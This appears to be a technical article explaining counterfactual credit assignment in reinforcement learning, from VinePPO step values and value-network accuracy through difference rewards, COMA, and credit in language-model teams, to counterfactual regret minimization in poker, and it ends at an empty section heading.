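Researchers can find out which step of an answer mattered by returning to an earlier point and having the model continue again. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does this during training. The model writes nine new continuations from the points before and after each step, and the fraction that end correctly is the estimated value of that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. If three of the nine continuations from before a step end correctly and eight of the nine from after it do, the step's advantage is 5/9.

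The value before the step comes from sampled continuations that may begin with a different step, so the alternatives are run instead of predicted by a network. One can also value a step the model did not take by adding it to the text and sampling continuations from there. These estimates average over new random choices, so they don't show how one particular answer would have ended.

The estimates are unbiased but noisy. With nine continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.17. Computing them also slows each round of training, which took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a smaller one. But each round improved the model more, so the larger model reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller model in about one third.

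Restarts take longer when the model acts in an interactive environment. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters needed three to six seconds for each step, so it used random moves for the continuations instead. In the puzzle game 2048, over 1,000 of these continuations could run in under three seconds. They give the value of a state for a player who moves at random from then on, so actions can rank differently than they would if the model kept playing.

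### How accurate value networks are

Researchers can also use restarts to check a value network. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated true values from 256 continuations at each step. The network's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for estimates from nine restarts. For most of training, the network identified the best of five possible next steps about as often as chance. It still seemed well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. A network can explain that much variance by predicting which problems are hard, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

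*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found direct evidence for this explanation in a test of about 5,000 partial answers to 1,000 mathematics problems. When the average score of 40 answers to the same problem was used as the value of every step, the mean error was 0.164. The value networks had errors of 0.152 to 0.169, and their estimates were nearly identical to the group average.

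Larger networks don't solve the problem. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained value networks with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found similar errors at every size. They then trained a language model to reason in words about a partial answer before it estimated the chance of success. Both kinds of model had to pick the best of several candidate steps:

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary value network | Model that reasons first |
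|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

GPT-5, without special training, estimated these values less accurately than the trained model, with a mean squared error of 0.129 compared with 0.051. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a value describes a particular policy, so an estimator must know how likely that policy is to finish the problem from a given step, as well as whether the step is sound.

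Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer a reason why value networks miss changes within an answer. With one reward R at the end, every position in the answer has the same training target, and the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of v_t within the answer

Here v_t is the estimate at position t and v̄ is the average estimate over the answer. The second part penalizes any change in the estimates over the answer. This penalty does not necessarily make the estimates flat, because over enough answers the average target at each position is still its true value. But neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so training on them changes the network in nearly the same way. Training on only three well-separated positions per answer reduced the error by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of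 the way through the answer.

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's estimates at least rise when a stretch of reasoning makes success more likely and fall when it makes success less likely. They compared the estimates with the results of 128 restarts at each of nine points in an answer. The estimates moved in the right direction 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. One answer included the false statement that an equation had only one solution, which reduced the chance of success by 0.992, but the network's estimate rose by 0.036. Most steps barely affect success, so random error in the restarts could explain some of the disagreement. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, a standard network's estimates moved in the right direction only 51.2% of the time, even for changes that stood out from the noise.

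Their remedy is to have the network estimate how much each token changes the odds of success and add up the changes on a logarithmic scale. By Bayes' rule, a token that is twice as likely in correct answers as in incorrect ones doubles the odds of success, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.67. In the fixed-policy test, this network identified the direction of the clearer changes correctly 53.9% of the time, still close to chance. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 45.9% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.5% for ordinary PPO and 38.5% for GRPO.

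PPO can work with such poor value networks because, with λ = 1, the network serves only as a baseline. If its estimates reflect only how hard the problem is, PPO becomes similar to GRPO. The gradient is still correct on average, but it contains little information about which steps deserve credit.

### What the comparison assumes

All these estimates assume that an action and its alternatives face the same environment. This is easy to arrange for a mathematics problem, because the prompt and the answer checker stay the same, and feeding the partial text back to the model restores the earlier state exactly. But an agent that has sent an email can't return to the moment before and send a different one.

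They also assume that a small change in the policy does not change how the environment responds. This assumption is why the transition probabilities drop out of the policy gradient, and without it the formula needs an extra term. Suppose a company trains a model to haggle with a supplier. In each group, four attempts start from the same opening price, and the most aggressive one gets the largest discount, so training makes the model more aggressive. The supplier notices and raises the opening price by $20. Every later attempt does $20 worse, but so does its group average. Subtracting the average removes the loss from the advantages, and training continues to make the model more aggressive.

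## How teams of agents credit one member by imagining it acted otherwise

Many tasks give a single reward to a whole team. For example, five units in a video game win or lose a battle together, and a group of language models submits one joint answer. If each member learns from the team's reward alone, useful, redundant and harmful actions can all receive the same reward, which also depends on what the other members did. If 100 members each contribute an independent random amount with the same spread, one member's action accounts for only 1% of the variance in the team's score. Credit assignment is the problem of working out each member's contribution. Most solutions estimate what the team would have scored if one member had acted differently and the others had acted the same.

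### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the difference reward in 1999. If G is the team's score, agent i receives

D_i = G(all actions) − G(the same actions, but with agent i's replaced by a default)

The default action could be to do nothing. The second term does not depend on what agent i does, so if agent i changes its action and the others keep theirs, D_i and G change by the same amount. An agent that raises its difference reward therefore raises the team's score. Wolpert and Tumer call a reward with this property "factored" in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. The team's score is also factored, but the difference reward removes much of the noise that the other members' actions add.

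For example, suppose three robots collect banknotes for a common purse. One room holds $10, another $5 and a third $2, and a second robot in the same room adds nothing. At first A and B both go to the ten and C goes to the five, so the team scores 15. Then B switches to the two, and the team scores 17. With staying at home as the default, the difference rewards are:

| Robot | Before B switches | After B switches |
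|---|---|---|
| A (takes the ten) | 15 − 15 = 0 | 17 − 7 = 10 |
| B (the ten, then the two) | 15 − 15 = 0 | 17 − 15 = 2 |
| C (takes the five) | 15 − 10 = 5 | 17 − 12 = 5 |

Before B switched, A and B each had a difference reward of 0, because the other would have collected the $10 anyway. If both had stayed at home for that reason, the team would have lost the $10. After the switch, B's reward rises by 2, as much as the team's score does. A's reward rises from 0 to 10, although A does the same thing as before, because the team now depends on A to collect the $10.

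A different default shifts D_i by an amount agent i can't influence, so it doesn't change which action is best. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, also describe a version called the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average score over the agent's possible actions. They tested it on a problem in which each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set whose errors should cancel out. Agents made slow progress when they learned from the team's score and did best when they learned from the aristocrat utility, which with 1,000 agents outperformed a simple search by a factor of up to 20.

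The guarantee covers a single decision in a given situation. Over a longer task, an agent's earlier actions affect later situations and therefore the scores it later subtracts. For example, a firefighter rewarded at each step for the burning it prevents could, in principle, earn more from a larger fire.

### COMA

To calculate a difference reward, one needs the score from a situation that did not happen. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, wanted to train teams in the strategy game StarCraft, which they could not rewind and replay exactly. Their method, COMA, estimates the missing scores with a neural network:

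1. A central critic sees the full state s and the actions u of all agents, and estimates the team's return, Q(s,u). Only training uses the critic. The agents choose their actions from what they themselves can see.
2. For each agent, the critic estimates the return for every action that agent could have taken, with the other agents' current actions unchanged.
3. COMA averages these estimates, weighted by the agent's own policy. The average is the counterfactual baseline.
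4. The agent's advantage is the estimate for the action it took minus this baseline:

A_i(s,u) = Q(s,u) − Σ_b π_i(b) · Q(s, u with agent i's action replaced by b)

Suppose robot B is equally likely to go to the ten or the two, while A takes the ten and C the five. The team scores 15 if B goes to the ten and 17 if it goes to the two, so the baseline is their average, 16. B's advantage is −1 for the ten and +1 for the two. As with a single agent's baseline, subtracting this one leaves the average gradient unchanged.

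The other agents' actions stay fixed only for the current step. The critic's estimate also covers the rest of the battle, in which every agent follows its policy and can react. The critic takes the others' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of the agent being credited. With 5 agents and 10 actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of one for each of the 100,000 joint actions.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small battles against the game's built-in opponent. Each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. The average win rates, in percent, were:

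| Team | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The ordinary baseline in the third column is the state value V(s), which does not hold the teammates' actions fixed. Replacing it with the counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap for every team except the wraiths. In three of the four battles, the central critic made a larger difference than the counterfactual baseline. For the mixed team of dragoons and zealots, a simple rule (run into range, then attack one enemy at a time) won more often than the average COMA team.

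### Where the counterfactual score comes from

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as a difference reward calculated from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. There are two main alternatives to a critic. If the designers know the formula for the team's score, each agent can use it to recalculate the score with a different action, and the result is as accurate as the formula. If they don't, they can train a network to predict the immediate reward and calculate the differences from its predictions, as *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) does. Immediate rewards should be easier to learn than the returns a critic predicts, because they don't change with the policy.

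The other alternative is to rerun a simulator. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) introduces a simulator for comparing exact difference rewards with a critic's estimates. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a spreading fire, and each chooses among 20 actions at every step. The simulator can restore its state at any moment, including the state of its random number generator. An agent's difference reward is the amount of burning that its firefighting prevents in that step, given the same random events.

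In a test where the fire spread with new random events in each replay, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times larger than when the random events were kept the same. 47% of the rewards were also negative, although firefighting in this simulator can never increase the burning.

Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each kind of reward. The score measures how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better:

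| Reward or credit for each agent | Burn score |
|---|---|
| The team's reward | 26.6% |
| Number of cells it treated at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Exact difference reward | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

Half of the policies trained with the critic had stopped changing by the end, which could have explained the poor result. Moghaddasi removed the limit that allowed this, but the score was still 27.3%.

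Moghaddasi then checked four of the critics by replaying each of an agent's 20 actions to the end of the fire. The critics explained 91% to 95% of the variance in the team's return. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large, and 20 to 42 times too large in a more precise test at earlier moments. For each critic, the choice of action made no difference to the replays in between 19 and 47 of the 64 decisions, yet the critic still gave the actions different credit. The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training.

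Value networks for mathematics problems showed the same weakness. Credit is the difference between two predictions, so a critic that is usually off by 2 cannot reliably rank two actions whose true values differ by 0.1, even if it explains most of the variance in returns that range from 0 to 100. The critic must also generalize to estimate the values of the 19 actions the agent did not take.

Credit that is too large by a constant factor would not matter, because the training algorithm rescales it. How the critics rank the actions matters more, but even 256 replays per action were too noisy to show whether the ranking was correct. The simulated difference reward counts only the burning prevented in the current step, so clearing a strip earns no credit for stopping the fire ten steps later.

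### Teams of language models

A team of language models that communicates only in text is easier to return to an earlier state than a physical event such as a fire. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used this ability to calculate credit for individual models.

The simplest method removes one member and measures how the reward changes. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward when the Solver answers alone. If both answers are right, the Thinker gets no credit, whereas a shared reward would encourage free-riding by crediting it anyway. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, this method raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points over a shared reward for four models.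 Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On AMC23, accuracy rose from 20% to 35% for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. The method also used more computation than the shared reward.

Removing a member leaves its teammates in an unfamiliar situation. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose C3, which instead replaces one message with others the same model could have written and lets the rest of the team finish each time. They show that removal adds an error that more runs can't reduce. The error is the same for every message the member might have written at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank, but it makes comparisons between members unreliable.

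In a team of two, C3 with four runs per message ranked the alternatives with a rank correlation of 0.69 to an independent set of 16 runs. Two such sets had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, while a critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29. In tests by Chen and colleagues with answers limited to 512 tokens, training with C3 gave 82.8% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 74.5% when every message received the team's score and 69.3% with a critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved the starting model by an average of 2.3 points over four benchmarks, and the critic by 1.2.

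C3 works less well in long chains. When Chen and colleagues split the runs in half, the credit for alternative first messages had a rank correlation between the halves of 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The noise per message did not depend directly on the number of agents, but the first message in the ten-agent chain barely affected the answer, so there was little to measure. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) adds that the computation required grows with the number of messages. C3 also requires that the text contain everything that affects what happens next, and it no longer does once an agent has changed something in the outside world.

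*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra reward evaluations by fitting a simple model that predicts the team's reward as a sum of one term per agent. To value an agent's action, the method holds earlier actions fixed, samples how later agents would respond, and uses the model to predict the reward. In a team that wrote programs, the average shortfall from a perfect score during training was 61% smaller than with a shared reward. But one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain, and in 22 of 30 paired runs the two methods ended with the same reward.

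A sum of separate terms can't represent a reward that depends on how actions combine. Deshmukh and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents score 1 if their numbers are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. Adding a term for each pair of actions raised the share of variance the model explained from 18% to 64%.

### Shapley values

The difference reward gave robots A and B nothing for the ten-dollar bill they both went to collect. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the credit instead. If members join the team one at a time, a member's Shapley value is the amount by which it raises the score when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. A adds $10 in the half of the orders where it joins before B and nothing in the rest, so its share is $5. B and C also get $5 each. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that make this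 division attractive: members with equal contributions get equal credit, irrelevant members get none, and the credits add up to the team's score.

The calculation needs a score for every possible subgroup, and a team of eight has 256 of them, counting the empty one. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) therefore uses an approximation for a planner that gives subtasks to workers. The paper describes the credit as Shapley-based, but each worker receives only the difference between the result with and without that worker, which would again give A and B nothing. The method averaged 32.6 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best method that gave all members the same reward. The share of worker calls that harmed the answer fell from 5.5% to 4.4%.

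He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, calculate true Shapley values in a task where subgroups are easy to score. Several copies of a small model search a collection of documents for pairs of statements that contradict each other, and the team's answer is the list of all the pairs they report. The score of any subgroup follows from the reports that its members have already written. With four copies, the results after training were:

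| Training reward | True pairs found | Reported pairs that were true |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.2% | 33.3% |
| Each copy's own score | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| The team's score | 8.3% | 15.3% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% |

With the first two rewards, the copies learned to report many doubtful pairs. Shapley credit assigns the blame for each false report to the copy that made it. But the calculation assumes that the members would have written the same reports without each other's messages. He et al. partly allow for this by passing half of a copy's positive credit to the members whose messages it cited.

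### When switching alone is worse but switching together is better

These methods all hold something about the other members fixed:

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Moghaddasi's difference reward | One agent's firefighting in one step | All other actions and the random events in that step |
| COMA | One agent's current action | The others' current actions, and everyone's policy afterwards |
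| Removing the Thinker | Whether the Solver sees any reasoning | The question and the Solver's policy |
| C3 | One message | Earlier messages, and the later members' policies |
| Shapley credit (He and colleagues) | Whose reports count | The text of every report |

These comparisons change one agent's action at a time, so they can miss gains that require agents to switch together. Suppose two agents each choose a or b, and the team scores 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. If both choose b, either agent switching alone would lower the score from 1 to 0, so each agent's counterfactual shows a loss of 1. But if both switched to a, the score would rise from 1 to 2.

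The estimates are accurate, since a perfect simulator would give these same numbers. This failure also differs from the greedy learner's mistake in the five-and-ten problem, because if agent 1 tries a while agent 2 keeps choosing b, it gets 0, which confirms its estimate. Choosing b is ratifiable because it is each agent's best action given that both are following this policy. Tumer and Wolpert point out more generally that agents with factored rewards can reach a score that no agent can improve alone, even though the team could reach a higher one.

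Which action the agents learn depends on how they start. If agent 2 chooses a with probability q, agent 1 expects 2q from a and 1 − q from b, so a is better only if q is above 1/3. Agents that start by choosing at random will learn to choose a, but agents that have already settled on b will keep choosing it. If agent 2 moves second and has learned to copy agent 1, C3 and COSAC would correctly value agent 1's switch to a at +1, because they let later members respond to it.

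Moghaddasi describes an older remedy, D++, for tasks that give a reward only when several agents act together. If a box is too heavy for one robot, a robot that goes to it alone has a difference reward of 0. D++ also calculates what the score would be if copies of the robot were there to help, so the robot gets credit for going to the box before a partner arrives.

### When the teammates are copies

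Now suppose that both agents run the same policy, which chooses a with probability p, and that each makes its own random draw. The team's expected score is

J(p) = 2p² + (1 − p)²

This is 1 if p = 0 and 2 if p = 1. The gradient of J is 6p − 2. Each agent's own counterfactual, with the other agent held fixed, contributes 3p − 1, and the two contributions add up to 6p − 2. COMA therefore calculates the correct gradient for copies, and the units in Foerster and colleagues' experiments did share one network. Although a change in p now affects both agents, training still moves towards b whenever p is below 1/3, because the gradient is negative there. At p = 0.1, both agents choose a only 1% of the time and exactly one does so 18% of the time, so the expected score is 0.83, lower than at p = 0.

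*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that if a symmetric team's shared policy is a local optimum, no single agent could do better by switching to any other policy. "Always choose b" satisfies this condition but earns half of what the team could get. To find the better policy, a learner would have to compare p = 0 with p = 1 directly, and so value whole policies instead of single actions.

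If the copies do not randomize and always see the same thing, they always choose the same action. One copy can't switch while the other stays fixed, so a critic has no data about that outcome and must extrapolate. Comparing "both choose a" with "both choose b" gives the right answer. This is a version of Demski and Garrabrant's question about two identical robots. Copies of a language model usually sample their words separately, but given the same prompt they sample from the same distribution. The more strongly that distribution favours one answer, the more often they act alike.

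## How counterfactual regret minimization values moves in games with hidden information

Poker players compete for the same chips and can't see each other's cards. A player deciding whether to call a bet needs to estimate what the call would earn, which depends on the opponent's hidden card and on how the opponent bets with each card. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) calculates such values for every move in a game, including moves in situations that the current strategy never reaches. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method and tested it on poker.

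### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays face down. A player can pass or bet one more chip. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip.

| Moves | Result |
|---|---|
| Player 1 passes, player 2 passes | The higher card wins 1 |
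| Player 1 passes, player 2 bets, player 1 folds | Player 2 wins 1 |
| Player 1 passes, player 2 bets, player 1 calls | The higher card wins 2 |
| Player 1 bets, player 2 folds | Player 1 wins 1 |
| Player 1 bets, player 2 calls | The higher card wins 2 |

Suppose player 1 holds the queen and passes, and player 2 bets. Player 2 has either the jack or the king, so there are two possible histories, where a history is the deal plus all the moves so far. These two histories form an information set, which is a group of histories that the player to move can't tell apart. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, six for each player. A strategy gives the probability of each move in each information set, so it is a policy with information sets as its states.

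Good strategies in this game involve randomness. If player 2 bet only with the king, player 1 would fold every queen, and player 2 could then profit by bluffing with the jack. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibria of Kuhn poker, player 2 bluffs with the jack one time in three after player 1 passes, and player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

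### Regret matching

The regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what the player actually earned, with the opponent's choice unchanged. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player who chooses rock against paper loses a dollar. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a dollar, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2.

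Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, turns regrets into a strategy. The player adds up the regrets for each action over all rounds, ignores negative totals, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the player would next choose paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player then chooses scissors and meets rock, the new regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

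Regret matching needs a payoff for every action in every round, including actions not taken. In rock-paper-scissors, the player can work out these payoffs from the rules after seeing the opponent's choice. In poker, a move's payoff also depends on hidden cards and later moves.

### Valuing a situation that the player avoids

CFR runs regret matching separately at every information set. The program knows the rules and plays both sides, so it can calculate expected payoffs instead of learning them from experience. For player i, the counterfactual value of move a at information set I is

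v(I,a) = Σ_h π₋ᵢ(h) · uᵢ(h,a)

The sum covers every history h in the information set. The term uᵢ(h,a) is player i's expected payoff after making move a in h, if everyone then follows their current strategy. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponents would make their moves leading to h. It leaves out the probability of player i's own moves, as though player i had deliberately played to reach this information set.

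Suppose player 1 currently always bets with the queen, and so never faces a bet after passing with it. CFR still updates player 1's strategy for that situation. Suppose also that after a pass, player 2 always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6.

| Player 2's card | Probability of the deal | Probability that player 2 bets | Weight | Payoff of folding | Payoff of calling |
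|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 | −1 | +2 |
| King | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose also that earlier iterations left a total regret of 1/12 for each move, so player 1's current strategy here is to call half the time. The update is:

1. The value of folding is −1/12 − 1/6 = −1/4.
2. The value of calling is 2/12 − 2/6 = −1/6.
3. The current strategy mixes them equally, so its value is −5/24.
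4. The regret for calling is −1/6 + 5/24 = +1/24, and the regret for folding is −1/4 + 5/24 = −1/24.
5. The totals become 3/24 for calling and 1/24 for folding, so player 1 will now call with probability 3/4.

If the weights had included player 1's own probability of passing with the queen, which is 0, both values would have been 0 and the strategy would not have changed. The greedy learner in the five-and-ten problem was stuck in this way because it updated its estimate for an action only when it took that action.

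These values are closely related to ordinary action values. Dividing the weights by their sum, 1/4, gives the probabilities of player 2's cards given the bet, which are 1/3 for the jack and 2/3 for the king. Calling then loses 2/3 of a chip on average, and folding loses 1. If player 1 had a positive probability of passing, it would cancel, because it is the same for both histories. Zinkevich and colleagues define the utility of an information set in this normalized form and multiply by the total weight when they calculate regret, so an iteration counts for less at information sets that the opponent rarely leads to in that iteration.

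*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that this weighting keeps updates above zero even at rarely visited information sets, which is true only if chance and the opponents might lead there. If player 2 never bet after a pass, both weights in the table would be 0, and player 1's response to a bet would stop changing. But player 2 also calculates the value of betting. If player 1 sometimes passes and would respond badly to a bet, player 2 accumulates regret for not betting and eventually starts to bet, which makes player 1's weights positive again. A bad response can persist only at information sets that the players would reach only if both changed their play, so neither can exploit it by changing alone.

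### What the theorems guarantee

After T iterations, a player's average regret is the most it could have gained per iteration by using a single fixed strategy throughout, against the strategies its opponents actually used. Zinkevich and colleagues give three results:

- The average regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive average regrets at the player's information sets.
- With regret matching, the average regret is at most Δ · N · √A / √T. Here Δ is the range of payoffs, N is the number of the player's information sets, and A is the largest number of moves available at any of them.
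- In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, if both average regrets are below ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by departing from the pair of average strategies.

CFR can treat each information set separately because a fixed rival strategy's gain over the current strategy is a sum with one term per information set. Each term is the rival's own probability of playing to that set, multiplied by the average counterfactual regret for the moves the rival makes there. These probabilities are at most 1, so no rival can gain more than the sum of the positive regrets. CFR can't ignore situations that the current strategy avoids, because the terms are weighted by the rival's probabilities rather than the current strategy's.

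For Kuhn poker, Δ is 4, N is 6 and A is 2, so the bound is about 34/√T. Guaranteeing an average regret below 0.01 chips would take about 11.5 million iterations, and halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

The average strategy weights each iteration by the player's own probability of reaching the situation. Suppose player 1 holds the queen. In one iteration, player 1 always passes and then calls any bet. In the next, player 1 passes only 10% of the time and then folds to any bet. The iterations get weights of 1 and 0.1, so the average strategy calls with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%.

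A short argument connects regret to equilibrium:

1. Player 1's average regret is the best it could do against player 2's average strategy, minus what player 1 actually earned on average.
2. Player 2's average regret is what player 1 actually earned, minus the lowest payoff to which player 2 could have held player 1's average strategy.
3. Adding the two cancels player 1's actual earnings. What remains is the total that the players could gain by switching away from the average strategies, and it is below 2ε.

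### What stays fixed within an iteration

When CFR values a call, it assumes that the player reached that decision and then called. It keeps the odds of the deal, the opponent's strategy and the player's own later strategy fixed. The opponent can still react to moves it sees, for example by folding to a bet, but how it reacts does not change until its next strategy update.

Regret therefore does not measure what the player would have gained by playing differently from the start, because the opponent would then have adapted differently. The equilibrium theorem holds without this stronger interpretation. In a two-player zero-sum game, a near-equilibrium strategy also gives some protection against prediction, because an opponent who knows the strategy can gain very little from it as long as they can't foresee the player's random choices.

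In Newcomb's problem, fixing the predictor's strategy within an iteration moves regret matching towards taking both boxes, because taking both earns a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box contains.

Because each player keeps adapting to the other, their current strategies can cycle. If player 2 bluffs too often, player 1 starts to call more. Bluffing then loses money, so player 2 stops. Calling now loses money, so player 1 folds more, and bluffing becomes profitable again. The average strategies do converge to an equilibrium, and Neller and Lanctot write that the most common misunderstanding of CFR is to think the final strategies converge to one.

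The circling does not always die out. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, ran four common variants of regret matching on a game with three actions per player and a single equilibrium. In three of the variants, the players could still gain a total of about 0.1 by switching away from their current strategies after 100,000 iterations. The lack of convergence is inconvenient when neural networks represent the strategies, because averaging the outputs of many networks is difficult.

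Researchers have since found versions whose current strategies do converge. Predictive variants count the latest regret twice when choosing the next strategy, assuming the opponent will play much as before. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) count it only one and a half times and have the players update in turn, so that each responds to the other's newest strategy. For two-player zero-sum games with one simultaneous choice, they prove that the error of the average strategies falls as 1/T and that the current strategies converge to a single equilibrium. They also give a game in which the same rule fails to converge if both players update at once.

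Updating the players' strategies in turn also makes CFR faster, often by a factor of 10 to 100. A popular explanation is that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a good prediction. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, tested this on games with two actions per player. They gave a predictive variant the same kind of information, but it used each new signal only once, without adding it to its running totals. Its final error was 5 to 154 times larger. In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, also from 2026, they prove that another variant converges to a single equilibrium without alternating updates.

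### Outside two-player zero-sum games

The proof that average strategies approach an equilibrium assumes that one player's gains equal the other's losses. Neller and Lanctot describe a game that doesn't meet this condition. Monica and Gary each choose between a film and a football match. If both go to the film, Monica gets 2 and Gary gets 1. If both go to the match, Monica gets 1 and Gary gets 2. If they go to different places, both get 0.

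Suppose Monica and Gary alternate between going to the film together and going to the match together. Each gets 1.5 on average. Monica would have averaged 1 by always choosing the film and 0.5 by always choosing the match, so she has no regret, and neither does Gary. But each player's average strategy is a coin toss. If they toss separate coins, they miss each other half the time and average only 0.75. Monica could then get 1 by always choosing the film, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium.

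When every player has low regret, the record of their joint play is still an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This means that if a mediator picked a past round at random and told each player to play as they did in that round, no player could gain much by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always play one fixed strategy. Players who choose independently have no mediator to coordinate them, so this guarantee does not give them a strategy to use.

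With three or more players, the theorem fails even if the payoffs add up to zero, because averaging each player's strategy separately loses any pattern in how the opponents' strategies varied together. Reaching an equilibrium would also protect a player less than it does in a two-player game. In three-player Kuhn poker, the second player can change strategy and shift winnings between the other two while all three remain in equilibrium.

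### Poker programs

Two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has nearly 10¹⁸ states. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands into a simplified game, called an abstraction, with 1.65 trillion states. They also sampled one deal of grouped hands per iteration instead of averaging over all of them, so each iteration visited only 18,496 states. After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet a perfect opponent in the simplified game could win less than 0.013 bets per hand against its strategy. After two billion iterations, this had fallen to 0.0022, compared with the 0.75 bets per hand that a player loses by always folding.

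This was much better than the general theorem guarantees. The abstraction had 57 million information sets. If half belonged to each player, with up to three moves at each, the theorem's bound after two billion iterations would be about 1,100 times the range of payoffs. Zinkevich and colleagues mention a tighter bound for poker. The measured results apply only within the abstraction, and an opponent in the full game could exploit the differences between hands that the program treats as the same.

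CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets negative regret totals to 0 after each iteration. A move can then come back into use almost as soon as its regret starts to rise. Without the reset, a move with a total of −100 that gained 1 per iteration would stay unused for 100 iterations. CFR+ also updates the players' strategies in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average. In 2015, the program Cepheus used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, after running for 68 days on 4,800 processors. A perfect opponent could win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game against it.

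In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, which makes the game far larger. DeepStack and Libratus, both based on CFR, beat professionals at the two-player version in 2017. *Poker AI* (Pinheiro, 2026) recounts how Pluribus then extended these advances to games with more players. The equilibrium theorem does not cover such games, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its match results.

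Abstractions require expert judgement and can leave out important details. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) introduced a method that instead trains neural networks to approximate what CFR would do in the full game. *BluffJAX* (2026) found that in tests with 100 iterations, the method nearly converged on Kuhn poker but had difficulty with Leduc poker, a slightly larger game.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

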